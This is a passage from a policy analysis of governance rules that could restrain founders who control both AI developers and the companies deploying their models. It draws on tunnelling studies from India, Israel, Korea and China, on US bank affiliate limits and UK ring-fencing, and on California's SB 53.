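The people at risk in nursing homes and on ferries were customers, so investigators had lists of them. Many of the people in Grok's sexualised images were not customers, much like people who live near a chemical plant. American plants have to report many of their emissions, but researchers had to count Grok's images themselves.

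Changes in the risk of rare disasters are even harder to detect. Akey and Appel could detect a change of a few per cent because factories pollute every year. Suppose an AI developer joins a group and its risk of causing a disaster doubles, from 1% to 2% per release. Its chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster would fall only from about 90% to about 82%, so ten such releases would be very weak evidence that it was still as careful as before.

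## Rules on insider deals in India, Israel and South Korea

Tunnelling is hard to detect, though it should be easier to detect than a small rise in the risk of a disaster, because companies report their profits every year. Company accounts don't list it separately, and money that a controlling shareholder has taken may look like a bad loan, an expensive purchase or an ordinary poor year. Researchers have had to infer tunnelling from odd patterns in profits or from what happened when a government gave outside shareholders more power.

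### Following a windfall through a business group

When an industry booms, most of its companies earn more, for reasons no single company controls. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, used this to test for tunnelling in India. They predicted each company's profit from how the rest of its industry was doing, then checked whether the profit appeared in that company or elsewhere in its group.

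Suppose a family owns 60% of company H and 10% of company L, which are in different industries. A boom in L's industry should raise L's profit by 100 rupees. L reports only 70 rupees more, and H, whose own industry hasn't changed, reports 20 more. This suggests that 30 rupees left L and 20 of them reached H, with the other 10 lost on the way or sent to a company outside the data. The family loses 3 rupees through L and gains 12 through H, while L's outside shareholders lose 27.

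If H's industry booms instead, H should keep all 100 rupees, because the family has no reason to move profit to a company where it owns less. This helps distinguish tunnelling from more innocent transfers, such as group companies insuring one another against bad years, which would move money in both directions.

The study used about 18,600 observations, each covering one company in one year between 1989 and 1999. An extra rupee of predicted profit raised an independent company's reported profit by about 1.05 rupees, but a group company's by only about 0.75. Group companies kept more of a windfall if their directors, often the family and its friends, owned more of the shares.

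Some of the missing money reappeared in other companies in the same group. The average company gained about 0.011 rupees for each rupee of windfall elsewhere in its group. Across the 15 or so companies in a typical group, these gains add up to roughly 61% of the missing money. The money came from companies where directors owned little, and it seemed to move through one-off and miscellaneous items rather than ordinary business.

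A decade later Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, argued that this influential result was wrong. The database had left out companies that later failed. After the publisher added them back and widened the coverage, the same years had over 47,000 observations. The original study had also treated up to eleven years of data on one company as separate pieces of evidence, which makes a result look more certain than it is. When Siegel and Choudhury corrected for this, the gap between group companies and independent ones was no longer statistically significant.

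They also offered an innocent explanation for the gap. Indian group companies do more manufacturing, while independent companies more often resell finished goods. A manufacturer spends more on electricity and repairs in a boom, so it keeps less of each extra rupee as profit even if nobody diverts money.

That is plausible, but one of their examples doesn't support it very well. In 2004 Himadri Chemicals, a group company, made a profit of 4% of sales, while Gujarat NRE Coke, an independent company in the same industry, made 47%. Himadri spent 7% of its sales on energy and Gujarat NRE almost nothing, so energy explains only about a sixth of the difference. The two companies made different products, which may explain the rest.

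Higher costs also don't explain why one company's windfall would appear in another company's profits. Siegel and Choudhury got materially different results when they reran the tests that depend on ownership, but so many companies had failed to disclose their owners that neither version is very reliable. Some of their tests linked government ownership to apparent tunnelling, although no family controls a state-owned company, so the method may also measure other things. They accept that a significant minority of Indian companies did take money from investors, but how much the average group took is still unclear.

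Simply comparing the profits of companies within a group can also mislead. Almeida, Park and colleagues suggest that Korean families may place their less profitable companies at the bottom of an ownership chain, so low profits there don't necessarily mean that anyone has taken money out of them.

### India's vote on large deals

In 2008 Ramalinga Raju, the largest shareholder of the software company Satyam, tried to move $1.6 billion of its money to two other firms he controlled. Investigators later found that Satyam had overstated its cash by more than $1 billion. India's Companies Act of 2013 then gave shareholders of listed companies a binding vote on large related-party transactions before they happen. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, adopted a similar rule. Shareholders connected to the other side of a deal can't vote on it.

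Li (2022), in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*, compared companies that the rule was likely to affect with other companies, before and after it took effect. Related-party transactions fell substantially relative to assets at the affected companies. In an earlier version, *Do Greater Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?* (2018), Li found an especially strong effect for financial deals. The deals that remained were more closely associated with profits, as one would expect if companies had dropped the worst ones. Share prices also rose on news that the rule was likely to pass.

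Li's comparison is reasonable but has weaknesses. If the affected companies had unusually large deals beforehand, some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The 2013 law also changed the rules on auditors, female directors and executive pay, so investors may have been welcoming those changes as well as the vote.

Outside shareholders used their new power. Li looked at 348 deals put to a vote in the first two years and found that 9.77% had more than a quarter of the votes against them, compared with 0.56% of other proposals at the same companies. He, Jain and Sunder (2020), in *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting*, report that Li found 7.78% of deals failed in 2014 and 2015, but only 1% failed in their own sample, which runs to 2018. The difference may be partly because deals needed three-quarters of the votes until India reduced this to a simple majority in 2015. Companies may also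 have stopped proposing deals they expected shareholders to reject.

Less encouragingly, wording seemed to matter. He and colleagues counted the optimistic and pessimistic words in companies' descriptions of their deals. Institutional investors gave more support to deals with optimistic descriptions, even though these companies did not go on to earn more. But share prices reacted worse when such deals were approved.

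Companies on the Bombay exchange reported 1,064 related-party transactions in 2011–12 and 63,025 in 2021–22, according to Singh and Kumar (2024). This rise doesn't by itself show that the reform failed, because SEBI widened its definition of a related party in 2018, and reported transactions can increase without any increase in tunnelling.

India originally required a vote on deals above 10% of a company's annual turnover. In 2022 SEBI added a limit of 10 billion rupees, so many more deals at the biggest companies needed a vote. In September 2025 its board approved a sliding scale that exempts many of those deals again.

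| Company's annual turnover (billion rupees) | Original threshold | Threshold from 2022 | Threshold under the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 10 | 50 (the maximum) |

SEBI wanted to spare large companies from holding votes on routine business. Vaishnav and Hinder (2026), in *Fast Deals, Fair Deals?*, argue that higher limits may encourage companies to structure their deals in ways that favour large conglomerates. The table gives some support to this worry, since only companies with turnover above 100 billion rupees gain from the change, and many of them belong to the groups the rule was meant to restrain.

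Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI would not have needed a shareholder vote under India's original rule, because Tesla's turnover is more than $90 billion. It would have needed one under the new scale, which has a maximum threshold of somewhat over $500 million. Tesla's other shareholders seem to have opposed the idea in the advisory vote of November 2025, so a binding vote without Musk might have stopped it. But Tesla's expenses under its agreements with xAI were only $4.0 million in 2025, far too little to require a vote under any version of the rule. Those agreements are more likely than the investment to cover Grok in cars.

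### Israel's veto over controllers' pay

Companies avoid proposing measures that shareholders would reject, so it is hard to learn from the votes they choose to hold. In 2011, Israel removed that choice for the pay of controlling shareholders who work for their companies. Until then, such a shareholder needed approval from only a third of the outside shareholders, and that approval never expired. Since 2011, he has needed a majority of them and has had to ask again every three years. The same applies to his relatives.

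Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, collected data on about 4,900 executives at 554 listed Israeli companies from 2008 to 2015. They compared controllers and their relatives with other executives, whose pay didn't need minority shareholders' approval. After the reform, controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they otherwise would have. The reduction was about 20% for those who had to win approval in 2011 and so had the least time to plan.

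Some individual cuts were much larger. Rami Levy, who controlled a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win approval, which reduced his total pay by 26%. Ilan Ben Dov, the chair and controller of a mobile phone holding company, took an 83% cut. At a wireless technology firm, the threat of a veto led the controller and his son to announce that they were leaving.

After the reform, 9% to 12% of controllers and their relatives also dropped off their companies' lists of top earners each year, up from about 6% before. Around 50 stayed in their jobs for little or no pay. Only about 30, or a tenth of those who dropped off, were replaced by executives from outside the controlling family. The veto therefore reduced what controllers took from their companies much more than it reduced their influence.

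This is the most convincing of the three national studies, because the law set the date of each vote and the researchers could compare people in the same companies. Fried and colleagues found no sign that companies raised other executives' pay to make the controller's look modest, which would have distorted the comparison. Controllers also didn't seem to replace the lost pay with bigger dividends. At the 108 companies with data, other related-party transactions fell by about half relative to assets.

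The amounts were modest, though. The average controller or relative on these lists earned about $400,000, so a 15% cut was worth about $60,000 a year. The researchers found no significant rise in the value of companies that made cuts. They also note an argument that Israeli courts have since relaxed their scrutiny of related-party transactions. If so, controllers may be taking more from each deal, even though there are fewer deals.

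Israel has kept the veto and has also restricted how groups are structured. A 2013 law limited groups to three layers of listed companies by the end of 2017 and two by the end of 2019. Fewer layers make it harder for a founder to control a company while owning very little of it.

### South Korea's outside directors

South Korea first tried to change who sits on the board. A law passed in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, required listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won to fill at least half their board seats with outside directors and to set up an audit committee.

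Black and Kim (2011) used the cut-off as a natural experiment in *The effect of board structure on firm value*. A company just above 2 trillion won should resemble one just below it, except that only the larger one has to change its board. They combined this comparison with three methods, including one that followed share prices around the announcements. They found that large companies' shares rose strongly relative to those of mid-sized companies, with a jump in 1999 when the government announced the reforms.

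A rise in share prices shows what investors expected the new directors to do, but not whether the directors later blocked a bad deal. The law introduced outside directors and audit committees together, so it's hard to tell which of them investors valued. Korea was also recovering from a crisis in 1999, so big companies may have outperformed for other reasons. Comparing only companies close to the cut-off reduces that problem but leaves fewer of them to study.

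The weakness of the 1999 law was that a controlling family could still choose the outsiders. South Korea's amendments to its Commercial Act in 2025 were partly an attempt to fix this:

- **Directors' duties.** Since July 2025 directors have owed a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. Before, they could defend a merger that was unfair to outside shareholders by arguing that it did the company itself no harm.
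- **Audit committees.** Since July 2026 the largest shareholder and its affiliates together can cast no more than 3% of a company's votes when shareholders elect or remove audit committee members. If a family owns 40% and everyone votes, it has 3 votes for every 60 held by others. Since September 2026 large companies have also had to elect at least two of these members separately from the rest of the board.
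- **Cumulative voting.** Since September 2026 large listed companies haven't been able to opt out of this system, in which a shareholder can put all their votes behind one candidate. If seven seats are up for election, each share carries seven votes, and investors with just over an eighth of the votes can be sure of electing one director.

These changes go further than the 1999 law, and controllers will look for ways around them. For example, a company that fills two board seats at a time instead of seven raises the share of votes needed to guarantee electing one director from an eighth to a third. Most Korean companies hold their annual meetings in March, so the first broad test of the new voting rules will come in 2027. The rules will make less difference at Naver, whose founder owns only about 3.7% of the shares.

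### When a director is independent only on paper

Independence rules are usually based on a director's past and present ties to a company. They give less weight to the director's hope of staying on the board or getting a post at another of the controller's companies. Lin finds that a director's chance of such a post depends on how many companies the controller has and how much of the decision-making rests with one person.

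Chinese companies disclose how each director votes, which allows an unusually direct test. Some of their directors owe their seats to an investor other than the largest shareholder. *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026) examines 10.8 million votes by directors between 2005 and 2018. The table shows the share of votes in which directors dissented.

| Who the director is | All proposals | Major related-party transactions |
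|---|---|---|
| Appointed by the largest shareholder | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Independent director | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Appointed by a smaller shareholder | 0.32% | 0.78% |

Directors backed by a smaller shareholder dissented on related-party transactions about seven times as often as independent directors did. Those whose backers held larger stakes were also more likely to dissent than other directors voting on the same proposal, so worse boards alone don't explain the difference.

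Even so, they voted yes more than 99% of the time. They may still have had influence, because directors told the researchers that they settle most matters before the meeting. Malenko and colleagues tested whether these directors kept bad proposals off the agenda by studying a change at the Shenzhen stock exchange. From 2014, it made opposition from shareholders with less than 5% of a company more visible than the Shanghai exchange did. Related-party transactions then appeared less often on the agendas of Shenzhen boards with directors appointed by shareholders who held just under 5%. There was no clear change where the appointing shareholder held just over 5%.

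### Letting outside shareholders choose some directors

Bebchuk and Hamdani would let outside shareholders decide, or at least strongly influence, who gets or keeps some of the board seats. They call these directors enhanced-independence directors. The controller would still choose most of the board and run the business, but the enhanced-independence directors would have a central role in examining conflicted deals.

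Several countries already give outside shareholders a say in choosing directors. Listed companies in Israel must have external directors, a type of independent director. Outside shareholders must approve each new one and can reappoint one whom the controller wants to drop. Italy reserves at least one board seat at each listed company for a candidate from a minority shareholder's list. In Britain, a company with a controlling shareholder must put its independent directors to two votes, one of all shareholders and one without the controller. If a director loses the second vote, the company can wait 90 days and hold another in which the controller takes part, so the rule can embarrass a controller but can't stop it from getting its choice elected.

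Bebchuk and Hamdani helped reform Israeli law along these lines, so they aren't neutral judges of how well it works. But their argument that it matters who can reward a director fits the Chinese voting data, which come from other researchers.

One objection to shareholder votes is that outside shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do. Jin and Wu studied an earlier Chinese rule that required outside shareholders to approve some of managers' proposals. Companies under the rule became slower to invest when profits rose, and lost value, apparently because they found it harder to raise money. A vote can block bad plans, but it can also block good ones that investors don't understand. Directors who can read the documents and question staff should make fewer such mistakes, which is a reason to prefer them to frequent votes.

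An investor might also use its director for its own purposes, for example to pass information to a competitor in which it owns shares. Founders may also refuse to list their companies in a country that gives other investors board seats. Britain was worried about losing listings when it loosened its rules in 2024 and dropped the shareholder vote on large related-party transactions, although it kept the two votes on independent directors. Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal reduces these risks by limiting the new directors' special role to conflicted deals. Because of that limit, it would do little about a dangerous AI release unless someone treated the release as a conflict.

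### How outside shareholders might vote on a risky release

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion and can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model now instead of finishing its tests. The early release adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so the release is bad for society. But the shareholders can't lose more than the $10 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is only $100 million. They gain $100 million on average, which gives them a financial reason to vote for the early release.

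In the earlier example of an early launch, the developer's outside shareholders stood to gain $30 million, more than the founder did. A director who answers to these shareholders would have the same reason to press for the release, even if the founder wanted to wait. Rules that protect outside shareholders could make it harder for a cautious founder to delay a release.

Large index funds might vote differently, because they own shares in almost every listed company. If $20 billion of the damage fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned 5% of each company would, on average, gain $5 million from its stake in the developer and lose $10 million on its other holdings, so it should vote no. This is a good argument for giving big investors some say over risks that could damage the whole economy. The argument is weaker for harms such as Grok's sexualised images, which were terrible for the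 people in them but cost other companies almost nothing.

Shareholders would also have to judge a model from whatever the developer told them. The Indian evidence on cheerful wording isn't reassuring here.

In most cases there would be nothing to vote on, because India's and Israel's rules apply to transactions and a founder can favour one company over another without one. In a draft article, Hamdani calls this indirect tunnelling and argues that stricter rules on insider deals can't eliminate it. He suggests wider disclosure and limits on what businesses a group may own. The Nvidia chips that went to X instead of Tesla may be an example. If a founder pushed one of his companies to adopt an untested model, there might likewise be no contract large enough to need approval.

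The Chinese study suggests how investors' directors could still have some influence. After the change in Shenzhen, related-party transactions that never needed a shareholder vote also became rarer at companies with these directors on the board. When the directors objected to such a deal and lost, support for the company's other proposals fell at later shareholder meetings. An investor's director at Tesla who was worried about Grok could threaten Musk with a similar loss of support, because he needs other shareholders' votes for things he wants, such as a merger, but the same threat would have little force at SpaceX.

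Israel's three-year limit on approvals might be worth copying for safety, whoever grants them. If a company's permission to use an affiliate's model expired every few months, the founder would have to ask again, and the approver could refuse by doing nothing.

China has also tried having a quasi-official investor, whose purpose isn't to make money, buy a token number of shares in selected companies and act as a shareholder. Cao, Xuan and colleagues found in *Governance by One-Lot Shares* that independent directors at these companies then dissented more often and that tunnelling fell. A public body could in principle hold a few shares in an AI developer and ask about safety at shareholder meetings. It would have less power than a regulator to demand answers, and in China the investor's official backing may have influenced managers more than its shares did. At SpaceX, a few shares wouldn't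 be enough to put a proposal to a vote.

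## Bank rules that separate a bank from its affiliates

The Indian, Israeli and South Korean rules protect shareholders. Bank regulators also restrict deals between affiliates, but they do it to protect depositors and the public. A bank with no outside shareholders still has to follow these rules, and its owner can't waive them.

The owner of a bank can lose other people's money. Suppose a founder wholly owns a bank and a struggling property company, and the bank makes the company a huge loan that is never repaid. The founder can lose no more than the bank was worth, and depositors, or the public body that insures them, bear the rest of the loss.

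### What American banks can do for their affiliates

Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit transactions between a bank and its affiliates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002), the limits are meant to reduce the risk to the bank and to stop it from passing its federal subsidy to affiliates. The subsidy comes largely from deposit insurance, which lets a bank borrow more cheaply than an ordinary company.

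The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* gives the text of the law, which lists the "covered transactions" that count towards its limits. These include loans to an affiliate, guarantees on its behalf, and purchases of its securities or assets. If a bank lends to an unconnected company that passes the money to an affiliate, the law treats the loan as one to the affiliate, so it still counts towards the limits.

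Two companies can be affiliates because the same person controls both. A shareholder controls a company by holding 25% of any class of its voting shares or by having the power to choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also decide that someone has a "controlling influence" over the company. Only this last test could cover a founder with about a fifth of the votes, as Musk has at Tesla.

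### The limits for a bank with $10 billion of capital

A bank's covered transactions can total up to 10% of its capital stock and surplus with any one affiliate, and 20% with all affiliates combined. Capital stock and surplus is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For a bank with $10 billion of it, the limits are $1 billion and $2 billion.

Suppose the bank's founder also controls a carmaker, a property company and a software company. The bank has already lent $700 million to the carmaker and $900 million to the property company. The table shows two further requests, each considered separately.

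| Request | What would happen | Most the bank could lend |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million for the carmaker | The carmaker would owe $1.1 billion, above the limit for one affiliate | $300 million |
| $500 million for the software company | All affiliates would owe $2.1 billion, above the limit for the group | $400 million |

If the bank lends the carmaker $300 million, the carmaker has to put up collateral of $330 million in state or city bonds, $360 million in most other debt, or $390 million in shares or property. It has to keep the collateral at that level, so if $390 million of shares lost a tenth of their value, it would have to add $39 million. It can't use shares or bonds issued by the founder's other companies, because these might collapse at the same time. A loan fully backed by US government bonds doesn't count towards the limits.

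Section 23B requires the terms of a bank's deals with its affiliates to be at least as good for the bank as those of comparable deals with unconnected companies. If there are no comparable deals, the terms must be ones the bank would in good faith offer an outsider. So if an outside carmaker in the same financial condition would pay 7% interest, the bank can't charge the founder's carmaker 5%, which would save it $6 million a year on a $300 million loan.

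The carmaker still can't borrow more than its limit, even if it pays 7%. A loan on fair terms can still go bad, so Congress limited the amount as well as the price. Delaware's rules on controllers' deals are less strict, since a fair price and a good process are usually enough.

A bank also generally can't buy from an affiliate a "low-quality asset", such as a loan with payments more than 30 days late, unless it committed to the purchase, after an independent credit evaluation, before the affiliate acquired the asset. This makes it harder for a founder to move another company's bad assets to the bank.

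### What British ring-fencing separates

The American limits apply to whatever companies a group has, while Britain makes its largest banking groups put ordinary deposits in a separate company, called a ring-fenced bank. A government-appointed commission recommended this in 2011, after the financial crisis, and the rules took full effect in January 2019.

A ring-fenced bank takes deposits from individuals and small businesses and provides the accounts, payments and overdrafts that go with them. It can't trade investments for itself, with exceptions such as reducing its own risks, and it faces tight limits on its dealings with other financial institutions. Groups with more than £35 billion of these deposits must hold them in a ring-fenced bank unless they do very little trading, according to *CP10/26* (2026) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that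 supervises banks. Five groups currently have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

The same parent still owns both the ring-fenced bank and the companies outside the ring-fence, so the PRA also regulates who makes the bank's decisions. In the main rules below, "the rest of the group" means the companies outside the ring-fence.

| Subject | What the ring-fenced bank must do |
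|---|---|
| Decisions | Be able to take them independently of other group companies |
| Independent directors | Have an independent chair, and make at least half of the other directors independent |
| Shared directors | Take no more than a third of its board from directors and employees of the rest of the group |
| Risk management | Have a chief risk officer who doesn't do that job for the rest of the group |
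| Internal audit | Have its own head of audit, who can go directly to the board |
| Deals with the rest of the group | Use arm's-length terms and have a procedure for settling disputes |
| Income | Avoid depending on the rest of the group for it, as far as practicable |
| Dividends to the rest of the group | Notify the PRA before paying them |

In 2016 the PRA adopted a definition of an independent director that is much stricter than the American stock exchanges' test. It rules out anyone who has served on the board for more than nine years, sits with a fellow director on the board of a company outside the group, or is associated with a shareholder that has significant influence over the parent.

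SpaceX's board would not meet the independence rules for a ring-fenced bank. A ring-fenced bank with a board of eight would need at least four independent directors as well as an independent chair. Musk chairs SpaceX's board, and of the five directors SpaceX counts as independent, at most Glein and Botha would qualify. Nosek and Jurvetson have served for well over nine years, and Ehrenpreis sits with Musk on Tesla's board.

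### The regulator's power over senior appointments

A British bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints people to its most senior jobs, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. If one of them leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in can start without approval, but the bank must apply within 12 weeks. The stand-in has to follow the same conduct rules as an approved manager.

The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) extended one of the approved roles to cover controllers and their representatives. The change applies to those with significant influence over the firm's management, according to *PRA publishes Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*, a note by the law firm TLT. A founder who ran a British bank from another of his companies might therefore need the PRA's permission to keep doing so.

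The PRA's ring-fencing rules don't stop a group from dismissing the ring-fenced bank's chief risk officer. EU banking law offers some protection, since a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from its board, acting as supervisor of the executives. The British approval rule offers weaker protection because it restricts whom a group can appoint as a replacement but still lets the group remove a risk officer it finds awkward.

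### How Britain is loosening the rules

The British government has decided to keep ring-fencing but relax it. The plans in HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (May 2026) would let ring-fenced banks do some currently forbidden business, up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk (loans and similar assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The Treasury thinks this could provide up to £80 billion of finance.

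The PRA also wants to delete its rules on sharing services. At present a ring-fenced bank can get regular services from the rest of its group only through a company that does nothing but provide services. Banks complained that junior lawyers couldn't work for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group, and that even property management was hard to share. The PRA now thinks other rules offer enough protection, because they require banks to have contracts that keep critical services running if part of the group fails.

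The government refused to make lending across the ring-fence easier. Some banks had asked for the change, but others feared it would damage depositors' confidence. The Treasury decided that such lending would make the two sides too dependent on each other.

Consultations on the changes closed in September and October 2026. The government and the PRA plan to finalise the changes in 2027, once Parliament has passed a bill it was still considering in July 2026. The bill would also remove many of the PRA's duties to make particular ring-fencing rules. The PRA could then drop a rule if it thought other regulations achieved the same purpose, so the governance rules may depend more on the regulator's judgement.

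The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (October 2026) also proposes a significant cut in the number of senior manager roles that need enhanced checks. This needn't weaken the approval system much if regulators keep control of the most important roles. The PRA has already cut the typical time for an approval decision from 62 days to 28.

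### Whether the rules have worked

The Fed relaxed the American limits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when they might have been most useful. In August 2007 it let Citibank and Bank of America each provide up to $25 billion of financing through affiliated brokerage firms. On 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, it temporarily let banks finance assets that their affiliates normally funded with short-term loans from other investors.

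These exemptions let banks pass on their federal subsidy to affiliates when it was most valuable, which section 23A is supposed to prevent. They may still have been sensible, because other lenders were pulling back and an affiliate's sudden failure could have hurt the bank as well.

In 2010, Congress made exemptions from these rules harder to get. The Fed must now notify the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and would have to pay for a mistaken exemption. The Fed can't grant the exemption if the corporation objects within 60 days that it poses an unacceptable risk to the insurance fund.

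Britain has also made an exception in an emergency. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failing British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1, and the government exempted that business from some of the ring-fencing rules.

Official reviews of ring-fencing have been favourable. In 2022, a panel of independent experts led by Keith Skeoch concluded that it had made the big retail banks more resilient and helped supervisors see what was happening inside them, but also found the regime too rigid. Kitco's *BoE says 'ring fencing' capital rules for retail banks need no big overhaul* (2024) reported that the PRA's own review found most of its rules were "performing satisfactorily". The PRA had modified some governance rules to suit particular banks, according to Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews ring-fencing rules* (2024).

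This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The government commissioned the first review, and the PRA was assessing its own rules in the second. Banks also had to hold more capital after the crisis, so it is hard to tell how much of their resilience comes from ring-fencing. None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so nobody has seen whether a ring-fenced bank could carry on while the rest of its group collapsed.

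The costs are hard to add up. Between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost these banks about 0.7 percentage points less than money from wholesale markets, according to research that the Treasury cites. An investment bank that had to borrow £10 billion from the markets instead of using deposits would pay about £70 million more a year, and might pass some of that on to its customers. However, deposits are cheap partly because the public backs them, so some of the £70 million is the loss of a subsidy that the investment bank arguably shouldn't have had.

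### Similar rules for AI models

Bank regulators wrote these rules about money. The AI versions below are inferences from them, and neither the Fed nor the PRA has proposed them in its banking rules. In them, a carmaker or social network with users to protect takes the place of the bank, and the AI developer is the affiliate that wants something from that company.

| Bank rule | Inferred rule for AI |
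|---|---|
| Independent credit evaluation before buying certain assets | The company adopting a model runs its own acceptance tests |
| No low-quality assets from affiliates | It doesn't adopt a model after a serious failure until someone has explained the cause |
| Market terms | It doesn't accept easier terms than an outside buyer would |
| Separate chief risk officer and regulator-approved appointments | It has a safety chief whom the group can't dismiss alone |
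| Contracts that keep critical services running if an affiliate fails | Its product still works when it switches the model off |
| Notice to the regulator before dividends | The group gives notice before moving a model or its safety staff to another affiliate |

Acceptance tests would cover the company's planned uses of the model. A carmaker might check whether a passenger could get the model to distract the driver, while a social network would worry more about whether strangers could use it to harm one another. The company would choose the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody could lower the standard to meet a launch date. Under such a rule, Tesla couldn't have installed Grok in July 2025 until its own staff had examined that week's failure.

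One objection is that the group would lose the advantage of sharing one strong safety team. The complaints about junior lawyers suggest that banning shared staff would be a mistake. The affiliate could borrow the developer's testers, as long as the affiliate's own staff decided what to test and whether the results were good enough.

The rule on terms would cover more than price. An affiliate would need written rights, at least as strong as an outside buyer's, to see test results, hear promptly about failures elsewhere, and delay or withdraw the model without a penalty. If the developer had no outside customers, the affiliate would have to work out what terms it would demand from an unrelated developer, as section 23B requires of a bank that has no comparable deal.

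This rule would be only as strict as the terms outside buyers accept. If those buyers are careless, as the Pentagon may have been with Grok, an affiliate could accept the same terms and still comply. Section 23A deals with this problem by requiring "safe and sound banking practices" regardless of what other banks do, and an AI rule would need its own minimum safety standard.

The safety chief would work for the affiliate and hold no job at the developer. The group could dismiss them only with the consent of the affiliate's independent directors, and would have to give its reasons to an outside body. At SpaceX, the outside body would also have to approve the dismissal, because Musk can replace the directors at will.

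A group would sometimes have good reason to remove a safety chief, who might be incompetent or might block everything. It could suspend the chief while the outside body decided, but a founder could then use the suspension to release a model the chief had objected to. To prevent that, any hold the chief had placed on a model would have to stay in force until an approved replacement reviewed it.

These rules work only if there is a separate company to apply them to. Section 23A treats most of a bank's own subsidiaries as part of the bank, and X and xAI are both now inside SpaceX. A ring-fencing rule could require SpaceX to give X its own board and safety chief, but that would be a much bigger intervention than regulating a contract between two existing companies. If the separate companies had different outside shareholders, the separation would also bring back the conflict of interest that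 the merger reduced.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

The 10% and 20% limits are the hardest rules to copy. A bank can compare a loan with its capital because both are measured in dollars. The risk of an AI model has no agreed unit, so a regulator couldn't tell a carmaker to take no more than 10% of the risk it could bear.

Even with a unit for measuring AI risk, the risks might not add up the way loans do, where two loans of $500 million make $1 billion. If a group puts the same model in a car, a social network and a medical app, one hidden fault could affect all three at once, and the harm in each would depend on what the model was allowed to do there. That harm could also far exceed what the affiliate paid for the model, whereas a lender can't lose more than it lent. The risk can also change overnight, because an update may give the model new abilities without a new contract.

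Bank capital also protects depositors in a way that has no real equivalent in AI. If a loan fails, the capital covers the loss and depositors get their money back. An AI developer could set aside money for victims, much as the carmaker in the example had to put up collateral, and that would make a reckless release more expensive. But the money, like a court award, couldn't undo serious harm.

The banking numbers can be imprecise, though. Before 2008, banks held mortgage investments that turned out to be worth much less than their accounts showed, and a supervisor has to use judgement to classify a loan as doubtful. Many of the British rules also don't require measuring risk. A regulator can count independent directors, check whether the chief risk officer has a second job, and refuse to approve an unsuitable replacement. Those rules should be much easier to adapt to AI than limits on capital.

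A cruder limit might still be useful for new models. A carmaker with 2 million cars on the road could introduce a new model in 10% of them, or 200,000, and wait a few weeks before adding more. This would limit how many people were affected by ordinary faults that show up in use before the company noticed them. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger, since a hundred people in biology laboratories could do more harm with a model than a million people asking for recipes.

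## AI safety laws and outside evaluators applied to a company group

Unlike British banks, which need a regulator's approval to appoint a chief risk officer, AI developers can appoint a safety chief without approval. But California has had a law on the safety of the most powerful models since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act also covers these models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

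Suppose a founder controls an AI developer with $100 million in annual revenue, a social network with $300 million and a carmaker with $5 billion. In December 2026 the developer finishes a powerful new model. The founder wants the social network and the carmaker to offer it to their users in Europe and America within a week.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
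| Is it in force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who must judge the risk? | The developer | The developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it follows the EU's code of practice |
| Must they be independent of the founder? | No | No | The developer's own staff needn't be |
| Does an affiliate's use trigger a fresh assessment? | Only if the model is new or substantially modified | Only if the model is new or substantially modified | It can, if the use changes the risk enough |
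| Can anyone outside stop the release? | Not under this law | Not on safety grounds | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

### How California counts affiliates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and sets stricter rules for large developers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

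The hypothetical developer earns a fifth of that on its own, but the three companies together earn $5.4 billion. It therefore has to follow the stricter rules, while an independent start-up with the same model and revenue wouldn't. According to the law firm Steptoe's note *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, affiliates might also include major investors.

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the developer's revenue threshold but places no duties on the affiliates. Only the company that trained the model has to assess it, so a carmaker in the group could install the model without examining it.

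A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside evaluators and organises its internal governance. But the developer chooses the tests, the pass marks and the people. A founder could write the framework and name himself as the person who approves releases.

Publishing a framework still limits the founder somewhat, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. But the developer can change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A founder could apparently drop an inconvenient test, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

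The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what SpaceX took in every 17 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. In the earlier example, the developer gained $50 million by skipping three months of tests and launching early, so a fine of that size would hardly matter.

### Whether a sister company is a "third party"

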